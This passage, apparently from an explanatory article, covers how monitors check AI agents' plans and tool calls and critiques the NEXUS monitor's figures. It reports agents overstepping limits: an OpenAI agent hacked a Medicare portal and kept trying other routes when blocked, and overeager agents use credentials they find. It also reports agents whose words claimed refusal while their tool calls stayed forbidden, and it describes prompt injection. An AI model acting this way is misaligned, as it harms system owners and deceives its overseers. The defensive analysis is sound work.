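# Monitoring the Action Plans and Tool Calls of AI Agents

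## Tool-using agents and the monitors that watch them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results until it has finished a task. A tool call is a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as `transfer(to, amount)`. An agent can use tool calls to read files, send email, move money or run commands. A monitor is a component outside the agent that inspects these actions and returns a decision on them. Some monitors read only the text that goes into the agent, and some reduce its behaviour to a single risk score. Others examine the proposed action: which functions the agent would call, in what order, with which arguments, under whose permissions and at what cost.

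Tool-using agents need such monitors because their tool calls can have lasting effects. An operator can filter a bad paragraph before anyone reads it, but may be unable to reverse a payment or restore a deleted table. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they run, adds that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute, too many for a human to review.

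### The agent loop

An office assistant might have four tools: `read_file`, `query_database`, `send_email` and `transfer`. An employee asks it to summarise third-quarter sales and email the report to the leadership team, a task Errico uses as a typical case. The run goes as follows.

1. The employee's request reaches the model together with a list of the tools, which gives each tool's name, a description and the arguments it takes.
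2. The model proposes a call, for example `query_database("sales by region, July to September")`.
3. Ordinary software around the model passes the call to the database, which executes it with credentials that the employee has delegated to the assistant.
4. The database returns a table of figures, and the software adds the table to the text that the model reads next.
5. The model proposes another call, this time `send_email`, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a call.

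The messages, tool calls and results form a record of the run, called the trace. Some agents first write a plan, which is an ordered list of the calls to make.

In this loop, the model never accesses the database directly. It produces text that describes a call, and other software executes the call. A monitor placed between steps 2 and 3, called a gate, can therefore stop an action before it takes effect. The loop doesn't include a gate by default. Microsoft made this point in an April 2026 post about the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for how agents find tools, call them and receive responses. The protocol has no built-in step that checks whether this agent may call this tool with these arguments at this time, so developers have to add one themselves.

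Developers could instead write safety rules into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. Microsoft tried this in an internal test with 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, and measured a policy violation rate of 26.67 percent. The exact figure deserves little weight because the test was small and Microsoft ran it while building a product meant to fix the problem, but the test still shows that instructions alone don't reliably prevent violations.

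### Where a monitor can read

A monitor can inspect a run at several points, and each point trades information against the chance to prevent harm.

| Point of inspection | What the monitor reads in the office example | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | The employee's request | The whole run, though no action exists yet to examine |
| Stated plan | The full list of intended calls | Every step of the plan |
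| Pending call | One call with its final arguments | That call and any later ones |
| Tool result | The table or file that a tool has returned | The result's influence on later calls |
| Finished trace | The complete record | Nothing in that run, only a repetition |

The plan and the pending call complement each other. The plan shows the order of steps but may lack some arguments. For example, the assistant cannot write the body of its email until the database returns the figures. The pending call has all its arguments but doesn't show the steps that will follow it.

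Products in use check an agent's tool calls at more than one point. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets developers attach their own checks to a run. According to Anthropic's documentation, one kind runs after the model has written a call's arguments and before the software processes the call, and another runs immediately after the tool completes successfully. In one of Anthropic's examples, a short script reads the pending shell command and returns "deny" if the command contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also checks pending calls and tool results, and it scans tool descriptions before the model reads them, because whoever runs a tool server can hide instructions there.

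### What a monitor can answer

The simplest gate either allows a call or blocks it. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), a monitor that checks whole plans, can also ask the user for confirmation or request a revision. These two extra responses cover plans that are neither clearly fine nor clearly dangerous. If the office assistant is about to pay a new supplier, the employee can confirm the payment in a few seconds. If it plans to fetch every column of the customer table for a report that needs only totals, it is better to return the plan and request a narrower query. A monitor's rules and thresholds determine which of the four responses it gives.

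Other designs use slightly different sets of responses. Microsoft's toolkit has three (allow, deny, require approval). Errico's specification includes "modify", where the monitor changes the call, and "defer", where it suspends the call until more information arrives. Errico's example of when to defer is an agent starting to replace credentials outside the usual maintenance window. There may be a good reason for the change, but the monitor does not yet have enough information to tell.

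When a monitor blocks an action, the run can continue, with the agent receiving the refusal as another result and proposing something else. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. This limit matters because an agent that keeps proposing alternatives may eventually propose a harmful one that the monitor fails to recognise.

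### A leak made of ordinary steps

Suppose the office assistant, still working on its sales report, proposes this plan:

1. `read_file("q3_review_notes.txt")`
2. `query_database("name, email and balance of every customer")`
3. `send_email("review@partner-audit.example", result of step 2)`

Each step is routine. The assistant reads notes every day, sales staff look up customers, and plenty of legitimate email goes to outside addresses. Together, the steps send the company's customer list to a stranger. The harm comes from the connection between steps 2 and 3, which a monitor that judges each call alone never checks. Hossain and colleagues describe the same pattern with a sensitive file in place of the database, and Errico calls it compositional risk. Microsoft acknowledged in April 2026 that its toolkit evaluated calls individually and did not yet correlate sequences of them.

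Context can also show that an action that looks alarming is appropriate. Deleting database records looks dangerous, but Errico points out that it is the right action if the user has asked the agent to "clean up my test data". A monitor that blocked every deletion would prevent harmful ones, but it would be nearly useless because it would also block the deletions users ask for.

The problem is harder if the company really has hired an outside auditor and the employee has asked the assistant to send them the customer list. The plan then consists of the same tool calls as the leak. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their approach. They note that when a harmful and a harmless plan share the same structure and differ mainly in intent, a monitor may also need to consider the prompt or the user's intent.

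### Where the harm comes from

The same three-step leak can have different causes. The employee may be dishonest and ask for it. Or the request may be innocent, but the notes file may contain a line, written by someone outside the company, telling the assistant to copy the customer list to the "auditors". This is called indirect prompt injection, where instructions hidden in content that the agent reads steer it away from its user's task. It works because the model receives the user's words and the file's words in the same stream of text.

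An agent can also take dangerous actions even when no one is attacking it. Anthropic includes honest mistakes and "overeager behavior" among four reasons an agent might act dangerously. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it found or deleting something that seemed to be in the way. Anthropic considers these cases hard to catch because the agent's reasoning isn't hostile and the action looks like sensible problem-solving.

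Excess permissions make all of these worse. Errico gives the examples of a calendar integration with full administrative access to a company's workspace and a database reader that can also write. With permissions like these, a small error has large consequences. The office assistant's `transfer` tool is also an excess permission, since nobody needs it to write a sales report.

Finally, an agent can do damage simply by doing too much. Microsoft describes an agent that keeps retrying a failing server until the services that depend on it go down too. Hossain and colleagues include budget overruns among the attacks their monitor should handle, since an adversary may push an agent to spend more than its owner intended.

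### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website that publishes non-sensitive statistics. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which its models looked up answers to questions about Australia. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) describes the break-in as apparently the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

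*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline of the incident that draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June it turned to the Medicare portal and found that it could run its own commands on the server, without an account or password, by sending them through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials.

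A check on the assigned task would have had little to flag, since research on medical spending is harmless, and the problem was in the agent's tool calls. The breach came to light through a review of finished runs. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. Whether a gate would have prevented the breach depends on what it checked. A rule that permitted any web request to a government site would have let the agent through. A check on the content of each request would have had a better chance. The prime minister said the agent kept meeting blocks and tried other ways to get the information, ABC News reports, so a check that took account of those earlier failures would also have had a better chance.

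### The reference monitor and least privilege

The idea of a checkpoint between a program and the things it uses is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the US Air Force's wish to let people with different security clearances share one computer. The main threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write a program to seize control of the machine. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of authorised uses. The list can take the form of a matrix, with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted operations in the cells.

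Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, did not meet this standard. It suspended its memory checks while performing certain functions for a user, and it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

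These requirements apply to agents with little change. An agent that can write files must not be able to rewrite the monitor's rules, and no route to a tool may bypass the monitor. The requirement that the monitor be small is harder to meet. A few dozen explicit rules can meet it, but a language model used as a monitor, called a judge, cannot, because nobody can test its behaviour exhaustively.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the companion principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For the office assistant, this means removing `transfer` while it works on the sales report. An injected instruction then can't make the assistant pay anyone, even if no monitor notices the injection.

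Neither idea fully solves the three-step leak. Anderson's matrix allows the assistant to read the customer table and to use email, so both actions pass their checks and the data leaks. The assistant may need both permissions for its job. Saltzer and Schroeder called the missing protection "confinement", which means giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. An agent that reads strangers' text poses much the same problem.

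### Counting a monitor's errors

A monitor can fail by missing a harmful action or by flagging a harmless one. Suppose a tester gives a monitor ten plans from the office assistant, four harmful and six harmless. The monitor flags three of the harmful plans and two of the harmless ones, five in total, so it misses one harmful plan and interrupts two harmless tasks. Four standard measures describe this result.

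| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful cases that the monitor flags | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the monitor flags | 2 of 6, or 33% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are harmful | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of recall and precision | 67% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67, or 67 percent. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a monitor needs both to be high to have a high F1. A monitor that flagged all ten plans would interrupt everything the assistant attempted, but with perfect recall and 40 percent precision, its F1 would be 57 percent, only ten points below the first monitor's.

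F1 also doesn't measure which response the monitor chose. If a tester counts everything except "allow" as a flag, a monitor scores the same whether it asks the user about a catastrophic plan or blocks it.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common harm is in the test. If the same monitor, with the same recall and false-positive rate, checks 1,000 plans of which four are harmful, it still catches three, but it also flags 332 of the 996 harmless plans. Its precision falls from 60 percent to below 1 percent, and its F1 to under 2 percent. Many benchmarks contain roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, while an office assistant may encounter no attacks in an ordinary week. Recall and the false-positive rate are therefore more informative than F1 alone for someone deciding whether to install a monitor.

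## What prompt checks and single risk scores can and cannot tell

Two simple kinds of monitor decide without looking at the details of an action. A prompt-level check reads the agent's input text, usually the user's request, and returns a verdict. A risk score is a single number, usually between 0 and 1, computed from a plan, a tool call or a piece of text. The monitor flags anything whose score reaches a threshold. The two can overlap, because a prompt check may produce a score.

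### What each approach discards

A prompt check does not examine what the agent does. When the employee asks the office assistant for a sales summary, the request is the same whether the assistant emails the leadership team or follows a planted instruction in the notes file and sends the customer list to a stranger. A check that gives one verdict on that request must be wrong about one of the two runs. If the check also scans the notes file, it may find the planted instruction, but it cannot show whether the assistant obeyed it.

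A risk score loses information in two stages. The score in NEXUS, the plan monitor that Hossain and colleagues built, starts by reducing a plan to nine features. These are the number of steps, the numbers of file, database and network steps, the number of different tool categories, the total estimated cost, and three yes-or-no flags for irreversible, sensitive and deleting steps. A logistic regression then multiplies each feature x by a learned weight w, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

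score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₉x₉ + b))

The nine features leave out the order of the steps and the recipient of an email, so sending the customer table to the company's finance director scores the same as sending it to a stranger. Adding the features into a single score also hides which ones raised it. An expensive plan and a plan that deletes a folder might both score 0.8, but the agent would fix the first by narrowing a query and the second by dropping a step.

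### The argument for inspecting actions

The argument for checking the structure of an action has three premises: agents cause harm through their actions, the same prompt can lead to different actions, and a single risk score doesn't show which rule was broken or how to fix the problem.

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still act on it when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts came in matched sets of three: a plain chat request, a version with tools available, and a version with tools and added pressure. The study used fixed code to check the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as leaving a required approval field empty. In chat, the models refused between 44 and 76 percent of the harmful requests. Of the requests that a model had refused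 in chat, between 10 percent (Command R 7B) and 52 percent (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call once the model had tools. The tool versions were also worded differently, because they named the tools to use, so access to tools may not explain the whole gap.

A model's words and actions can also conflict within a single run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models on requests for data that the agent should not access. In one run, the model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it had also called tools to query clinical data and export a document with forbidden settings. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs that ended in a refusal. The study judged refusal by the final message alone, so in some of these runs the model may have fetched the data and then declined to pass it on. A monitor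 that read only the final message would still have missed the fetch.

The same experiment supports the premise that one prompt can lead to different actions. On the same requests and under a neutral system prompt, the share of runs without a forbidden call ranged from 21 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 to 80 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing only the system prompt raised GPT-5.2's share from 16 to 73 percent. Much of the difference between models comes from how often they call any tool. Among runs with at least one call, the share ranged only from 11 to 24 percent. But a check on the user's request can't distinguish a run with no calls from one with a forbidden call, since both begin with the same text.

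Both studies show that an agent's own refusals don't reliably protect its tools, but neither shows that a separate prompt check would have failed. The requests were harmful and the agent should have refused them, so a filter that recognised them could have stopped the run before any tool call. Harm is harder for a prompt check to catch when the request contains nothing to flag, as in the Medicare portal breach, where the assigned task was research on medical spending.

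### How much the text gives away

How much a prompt check catches depends on what it looks for. *FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two very different checks on 107 attacks against a financial agent. One was PromptGuard, a small classifier that detects phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore all previous instructions". It allowed all 311 steps it scanned. The attackers did not need such phrases because they impersonated people in authority, forged documents or argued their case. One argued that the agent should approve a 20-million-yuan invoice because the applicant was a listed company with guaranteed credibility.

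The other check was a set of fixed rules written for financial requests. The rules look at the type of action requested, the amount of money, signs of pressure, and references to approvals that don't exist. Before any tool had run, they flagged 53 of the 107 attacks (49.5 percent recall) and 3 of 107 legitimate cases (a 2.8 percent false-positive rate). The text therefore contained usable evidence in about half the attacks, but finding it required rules that fit the domain. Jia and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and ran each case once, so the rates may not carry over to other requests.

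How well a general content filter works also depends on the type of harm. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier, on a hand-built set of 60 tool calls, where it flagged 85 percent of the violations and 9 percent of the harmless calls. On instructions from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, it flagged only 54 percent of the attackers' goals and 10 percent of the users' tasks. An attacker's goal may contain no harmful content. For example, an instruction to forward a file can be an ordinary request when it comes from the user but an attack when it comes from a stranger's email.

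### The NEXUS score on its own

Hossain and colleagues tested how well a single risk score works alone by disabling the rest of the NEXUS monitor. On 128 synthetic plans, 103 harmful and 25 harmless, the score alone reached an F1 of 0.549, compared with 0.949 for the full monitor. They attribute the gap to the score's scalar form, writing that a single number with no symbolic signal cannot distinguish plans that exceed a budget or need confirmation or revision.

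The paper's appendix contradicts this explanation. It describes a refit of the same kind of model on the same nine features, and further models with five more features that count suspicious findings in the plan's arguments. Each of these models still reduces a plan to one number before deciding whether to flag it. The counts below follow from the reported precision, recall and error rates.

| Monitor | Harmful plans flagged, of 103 | Harmless plans flagged, of 25 | F1 reported | F1 from the counts |
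|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed score alone | 39 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| Same nine features, refitted | 97 | 1 | 0.949 | 0.965 |
| Nine features plus five from arguments | 97 | 0 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Small neural network, all 14 features | 103 | 25 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| Full NEXUS | 97 | 1 | 0.949 | 0.965 |

Refitting the model on the same features caught 58 more harmful plans and added one false alarm. Adding the argument features removed that false alarm but caught no more harmful plans. On the reported F1 values, the refit closes 0.400 of the 0.421 gap between the deployed score and the best learned model, or 95 percent, and the added features close the other 5 percent. On the recomputed values, the refit closes 99 percent. Since the refit and the added features together close the whole gap, none of it is due to expressing risk as a single score.

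The deployed score most likely missed 64 of the 103 harmful plans because its threshold was too high, which would also explain why it raised no false alarms. The appendix gives that threshold as 0.70 but doesn't give one for the refit, where the usual default would be 0.5. The threshold may not explain the whole difference, because the refit learned from 300 plans, whereas the deployed model learned from 240 and used another 60 for calibration. But only 33 of the harmful plans were the budget, confirmation and revision cases that a single score supposedly can't catch, and the refit caught at least 27 of those, since it missed six plans in total.

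Several figures in the paper are inconsistent. The paper reports an F1 of 0.949 for both the refit and NEXUS itself, but the refit's precision of 0.990 and recall of 0.942 give an F1 of 0.965, as do the published error counts for NEXUS. The neural network's results are the same as those of a monitor that flags every plan, yet its F1 of 0.892 is still far higher than that of the deployed score, which never interrupted a harmless plan. The training, validation and test sets add up to 491 plans, but the benchmark has only 428, so some plans must appear in more than one set.

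The refitted models' high scores are also little evidence of how they would perform on real agents. Nearly all the plans came from a small set of templates, so a model could score well by learning patterns that appeared in both the training and test plans. The results do show that a single number was enough to separate harmful from harmless plans in this dataset.

### Choosing a response

The case against single risk scores is stronger when the monitor has to choose among NEXUS's four responses: allow, block, confirm or revise. Of the 128 plans, the deployed score alone picked the right response only for the 25 harmless ones that it allowed. All 39 plans that it flagged got the wrong response. This is partly due to the set-up, because under NEXUS's policy the score can at most trigger a request for confirmation when no rule has fired.

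A monitor could set several thresholds on a single risk score and use them to allow, confirm or block an action in order of severity. Revision doesn't fit on this scale, because a plan needs revision when some part of it is wrong, and the agent has to know which part. The refitted models in the appendix give only a yes-or-no answer, so their results don't show whether a similar model trained to choose among the four responses would do as well as the rules.

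One remedy is to report the reasons for a risk score along with the score. The system that Jia and colleagues built sends the agent and a judge the name and strength of each warning sign, for example coercion at 0.85. On 856 recorded attack scenarios, the agent itself refused in 22.1 percent of cases with this system and in 6.4 percent with a judge that only checked each step. Attacks succeeded in 20.1 percent of cases with this system and in 24.1 percent with the step-checking judge. The two systems also differed in several other ways, including memory and the choice of judge, so the named warning signs may explain only part of the improvement.

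Gupta and colleagues found another score that predicts harm without showing how to repair it, this time in models' internal activity. They compared each model's activity on harmful and benign chat prompts, used the average difference as a "refusal direction", and measured how strongly new prompts activated it. Weak activation predicted unsafe tool calls with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring the activation to its level in chat eliminated some unsafe calls, but mostly because the model stopped calling tools, and it rarely made a safer call instead.

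### What calibration fixes

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of harm, so that about 70 percent of the plans scoring 0.7 turn out to be harmful. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. To compute it, a tester sorts the plans into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of harmful plans, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

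ECE = Σ (plans in bin ÷ all plans) × |average score in bin − harmful share in bin|

If a bin holds 20 plans that score about 0.7 and 18 of them are harmful, its gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

Platt scaling reduces this error by passing the raw score s through a second logistic curve, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(as + b)). The constants a and b are fitted to labelled plans set aside for this purpose. In NEXUS, Hossain and colleagues used 60 such plans, and the error on the test set fell from 0.085 to 0.013. They call this the lowest error of the methods they tried, but their table gives 0.012 for isotonic regression. They rejected that method, which is more flexible, as unstable on so few plans. The difference between the two errors means little, because the 128 test plans were spread over 15 bins, with fewer than nine per bin on average.

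With a calibrated score, an operator who sets the threshold at 0.7 knows roughly what chance of harm triggers a flag. But Platt scaling doesn't change the ranking of the plans as long as the slope a is positive, so some threshold on the raw score would flag the same plans. Calibration also can't recover the recipient's address or the order of steps, or identify a broken rule.

The calibration figures also bear on why the deployed score missed so many harmful plans. Hossain and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.041. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the risk score and the outcome, counting harmful as 1 and harmless as 0. If 64 harmful plans scored below 0.70, each contributed more than 0.3² = 0.09, and the Brier score would have to exceed 64 × 0.09 ÷ 128 = 0.045. The reported Brier score and the 64 misses therefore can't both be correct for the same risk score at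 that threshold. Elsewhere the paper gives the threshold as 0.75, which would remove the contradiction, but only if the missed plans scored above 0.71 on average. In that case most of the missed plans would have scored just under the threshold, and a slightly lower one would have caught many of them.

A calibrated score also depends on how common harm was in the data used to produce it. If a plan scores 0.90 in the NEXUS test, the odds that it is harmful are 9 to 1. The odds for a random plan in that test are already 103 to 25, or 4.12 to 1, so this plan's features raise the odds only by a factor of 9 ÷ 4.12 = 2.18. In an office where one plan in a hundred is harmful, the same factor turns odds of 1 to 99 into 2.18 to 99, a probability of about 2 percent. An operator who kept the original threshold there would greatly overestimate the risk.

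Ray calibrates the threshold instead of the score, setting it from the scores of known violations so that the expected share of missed violations stays below a target. With a target of 5 percent on the AgentDojo instructions, all 23 judges had to block everything, because the calibration sample, half of the 35 violations, was too small to support any other threshold. With a target of 10 percent, the judge Gemma 2 9B missed about 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of harmless instructions. The method limits the risk of a miss, but it can't make a weak score better at separating violations from harmless instructions.

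### When the request contains the evidence

Prompt checks have the advantage when two requests lead to the same tool calls and only one is harmful. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with many such pairs, made by rewriting each harmful task as a harmless one on the same topic. In one pair, the harmful task asks the agent for a website where people can trade illegal drugs anonymously, and the harmless one asks for a website for trading handmade crafts anonymously. Both tasks list the same three search tools and the same tool for finding a web host. In another pair, the agent uses the same six tools to send a person either threats or messages of support.

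NEXUS did poorly on this benchmark. On 176 harmful and 176 benign tasks, it reached an F1 of 0.591, with a precision of 0.508 and a recall of 0.705. It therefore flagged about 70 percent of the harmful tasks and 68 percent of the benign ones. Flagging every task would have given an F1 of 0.667.

Hossain and colleagues tested NEXUS on plans made from the list of tool names in each AgentHarm task. The plans included neither the prompt nor the tools' arguments, so NEXUS had no access to the request or the content of any email or post. They conclude that plan-level monitors of any kind are "structurally blind here", which goes further than the test can support. In an AgentHarm task about buying a fake passport, the benchmark's grading code checks the address of the agent's email and uses a language model to check whether the text asks for a passport. The harm is therefore visible in the tool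 call once the agent has written the email. The drug website supports their point better, because the site's code appears in the agent's final answer and the tool calls only search for a host.

Language models that read the tasks do much better. Ray had eight of them rate 176 harmful and 176 benign AgentHarm tasks from 0 to 100. The best, Cohere's Command A, reached an AUC of 0.94, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.58. The best result here therefore came from reading the task's text and giving it a single risk score, both of which the argument for structure criticises. But an AUC doesn't measure how many harmful tasks a monitor will miss or how many benign ones it will block at a particular setting. Command A missed 16 percent of harmful tasks and blocked 16 percent of benign ones at one average setting, and missed 3 percent but blocked 38 percent at another. Ray therefore recommends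 stating target rates for misses and false blocks rather than relying on AUC alone.

These results probably overstate how well prompt checks work, because AgentHarm's harmful tasks are explicitly malicious, while a real fraudster can describe a fraud in ordinary business language. Ray found that text visible to a judge can also sway its score.

Monitors that examine individual tool calls still need information about what the user wanted. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard that inspects each call before it runs. In its error analysis, the most frequent problem was missed malicious intent, at 19.8 percent. The guard model in *ToolSafe* (2026) first predicts whether the user's request is harmful, then whether the proposed call is linked to a third-party attack, and finally whether the call is safe. A monitor for the office assistant that has both the request and the plan could recognize that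 emailing the customer list to an outside auditor fits a request that names the auditor, but not a request for a sales summary.

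## Checking a whole plan before it runs

A monitor can judge a plan's steps together only if the agent states them in a form software can read. A structured plan is an ordered list of intended tool calls in which every step has the same labelled fields. In NEXUS, Hossain and colleagues give each step a tool name, its arguments, a side-effect class (file, database, network, or compute), flags for irreversible actions and sensitive data, the permissions it needs, and an estimated cost. The plan also comes with a context that holds the agent's available permissions, its remaining budget, earlier tool outputs, and the session's policy settings.

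In this form, the office assistant's three-step leak might look as follows, with made-up costs.

| Step | Call | Side effect | Irreversible | Sensitive | Permission | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_file("q3_review_notes.txt")` | File | No | No | Read files | $0.01 |
| 2 | `query_database("name, email and balance of every customer")` | Database | No | Yes | Read customer table | $0.05 |
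| 3 | `send_email("review@partner-audit.example", result of step 2)` | Network | Yes | Yes | Send outside mail | $0.01 |

A free-text plan for the same task might read "I'll check the notes, look up our customers and send the auditors what they need". A person can follow that, but it leaves out the columns and the address, and it has no permission or cost field for a rule to check. The structured plan has those fields and, unlike a single pending call or a finished trace, lists every step before any of them runs.

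The labels matter as much as the steps, because a rule against irreversible actions won't catch an irreversible step that is labeled reversible. An operator can reduce this risk by labeling each tool in advance instead of letting the agent fill in the labels. When Hossain and colleagues tested NEXUS on plans from other benchmarks, they inferred the labels from keyword tables, so a tool with an unusual name could have received the wrong labels.

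### How NEXUS reaches a decision

NEXUS combines three signals: a set of rules, an argument inspector and the calibrated nine-feature risk score. Six of its nine rules cover permissions, irreversible actions, sensitive access, network access, budget limits and suspicious patterns. Hossain and colleagues added three more during development:

- A scope-ambiguous action changes security settings through an insecure flag. Its severity is high, or critical if it grants unlimited access.
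- A broad-scope operation uses a wildcard, such as `sales/*`, to select files or data. Its severity is medium.
- An externally driven action is a privileged operation that untrusted input has prompted. Its severity is high.

The paper gives severities only for these three. The argument inspector searches each step for credentials, sensitive file paths, sensitive tables or fields, and suspicious web addresses. Its findings count as violations, just as broken rules do.

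NEXUS then works down a fixed list, or cascade, and gives the first response whose condition holds:

1. Two or more critical violations: block.
2. One critical violation and a score of at least 0.75: block.
3. One critical violation and a lower score: ask the user to confirm.
4. Any high-severity violation: ask the user to confirm.
5. Any medium-severity violation: return the plan for revision.
6. A score of at least 0.70: ask the user to confirm.
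7. Anything else: allow.

Four plans from the office assistant show how this works. The scores are made up. In these examples, irreversible payments, access to the customer table and email to an unknown outside address each count as critical.

| Plan | Violations | Score | Condition that decides | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query sales totals by region, then email them to the leadership team | None | 0.10 | Nothing else applies | Allow |
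| Read `sales/*`, then email a summary to the leadership team | One medium (wildcard) | 0.20 | A medium violation | Revise |
| Pay a new supplier $900 | One critical (irreversible payment) | 0.40 | One critical violation, score below 0.75 | Confirm |
| Read the notes, query all customers, email the result to a stranger | Two critical (customer table, outside address) | 0.60 | Two critical violations | Block |

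The agent could resubmit the second plan with a list of the files it needs. The response to the leak depends on the severity of each violation. If email to an unknown address were only a high-severity violation, the plan would have one critical violation and a score of 0.60, and NEXUS would ask the employee to confirm it. That would probably stop a leak that began with a planted instruction, but not one the employee had requested.

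NEXUS's cascade checks for medium violations before it checks the score alone, so an extra problem can remove the human check. A plan with no violations and a score of 0.90 goes to the user, but if the same plan also contains a wildcard, it goes back to the agent.

Revision also depends on rules that produce medium violations. Hossain and colleagues wrote 200 further plans without using the vocabulary of their rules, and 40 of these needed revision. NEXUS asked for confirmation on 25 of the 40, allowed the other 15 and never requested a revision.

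### What the score contributes

The score has most of its effect on plans with exactly one critical violation, where it determines whether the system blocks the plan or asks the user to confirm it. It changed the response from confirmation to blocking for 35 of the 128 synthetic test plans, correctly in every case. Hossain and colleagues credit it with raising the share of correct responses from 36.7 to 64.1 percent.

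This comparison overstates the value of the score, because the rule-only version of NEXUS sent those 35 plans to the user even though each had a critical violation. A simpler rule that blocks any plan with a critical violation would have blocked all 35 without a score. The score is useful only if it also identifies plans with one critical violation that should go to the user instead, and this comparison doesn't test that.

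### A loss function that never favours blocking

Hossain and colleagues also define a loss, a number that measures how badly a monitor performs, so that lower is better:

loss = average of [λₛ × (harmful plan allowed) + λₒ × (harmless plan not allowed) + λ꜀ × (cost of the response)]

Each of the first two brackets equals 1 when the description inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the three λs are weights. The penalty for the response is 0 for allowing, 0.1 for revision, 0.3 for confirmation and 1 for blocking. With all weights set to 1, a single plan adds the following amount.

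| Response | Loss if the plan is harmful | Loss if the plan is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1.0 | 0 |
| Revise | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Confirm | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Block | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Blocking a harmful plan gives the same loss as letting it run. A larger λₛ increases the loss for allowing the plan, but it doesn't make blocking better than revision. Uncertainty about the plan doesn't favour confirmation or blocking either, since revision has a lower loss than either of them in both columns. A monitor that minimised this loss would allow some plans, send all the others back for revision, and never block anything or ask the user.

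The loss also penalises what Hossain and colleagues present as the main gain from NEXUS. Each of the 35 plans correctly moved from confirmation to blocking adds 0.7 more to the total loss than before, which raises the average loss on the test by 35 × 0.7 ÷ 128 = 0.19.

The reported choice of thresholds also conflicts with the formula. Hossain and colleagues report that a blocking threshold of 0.75 gives the lowest loss for all 25 combinations of weights they tried. But raising the threshold can only turn blocks into confirmations, which add less to the loss. They also tried 0.85, where F1 stayed the same but the share of correct responses fell. Some blocks must therefore have become confirmations, so the loss should have been lower at 0.85 than at 0.75.

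A better objective would charge for the harm that remains after each response, and would charge for the interruption only when the plan was harmless:

expected cost = p × H × r + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the probability that the plan is harmful, H is the size of the harm, r is the chance that the harm still happens after the response, and b is the penalty for giving that response to a harmless plan. As an illustration, suppose H is 20, NEXUS's values for b are kept, and r is 1 for allowing, 0.3 for revision, 0.1 for confirmation and 0 for blocking.

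| Probability of harm | Allow | Revise | Confirm | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 1.00 | Allow |
| 2% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.98 | Revise |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.90 | Confirm |
| 50% | 10.00 | 3.05 | 1.15 | 0.50 | Block |

Each response is now the best one for some plans. In practice r would also vary from plan to plan. Revision removes nearly all the risk from a wildcard, because the agent can name the files instead. But if a planted instruction is steering the agent, it may only revise the plan into a less obvious version of the same leak. For confirmation, r depends on how carefully the user reads the request.

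### When only the combination is dangerous

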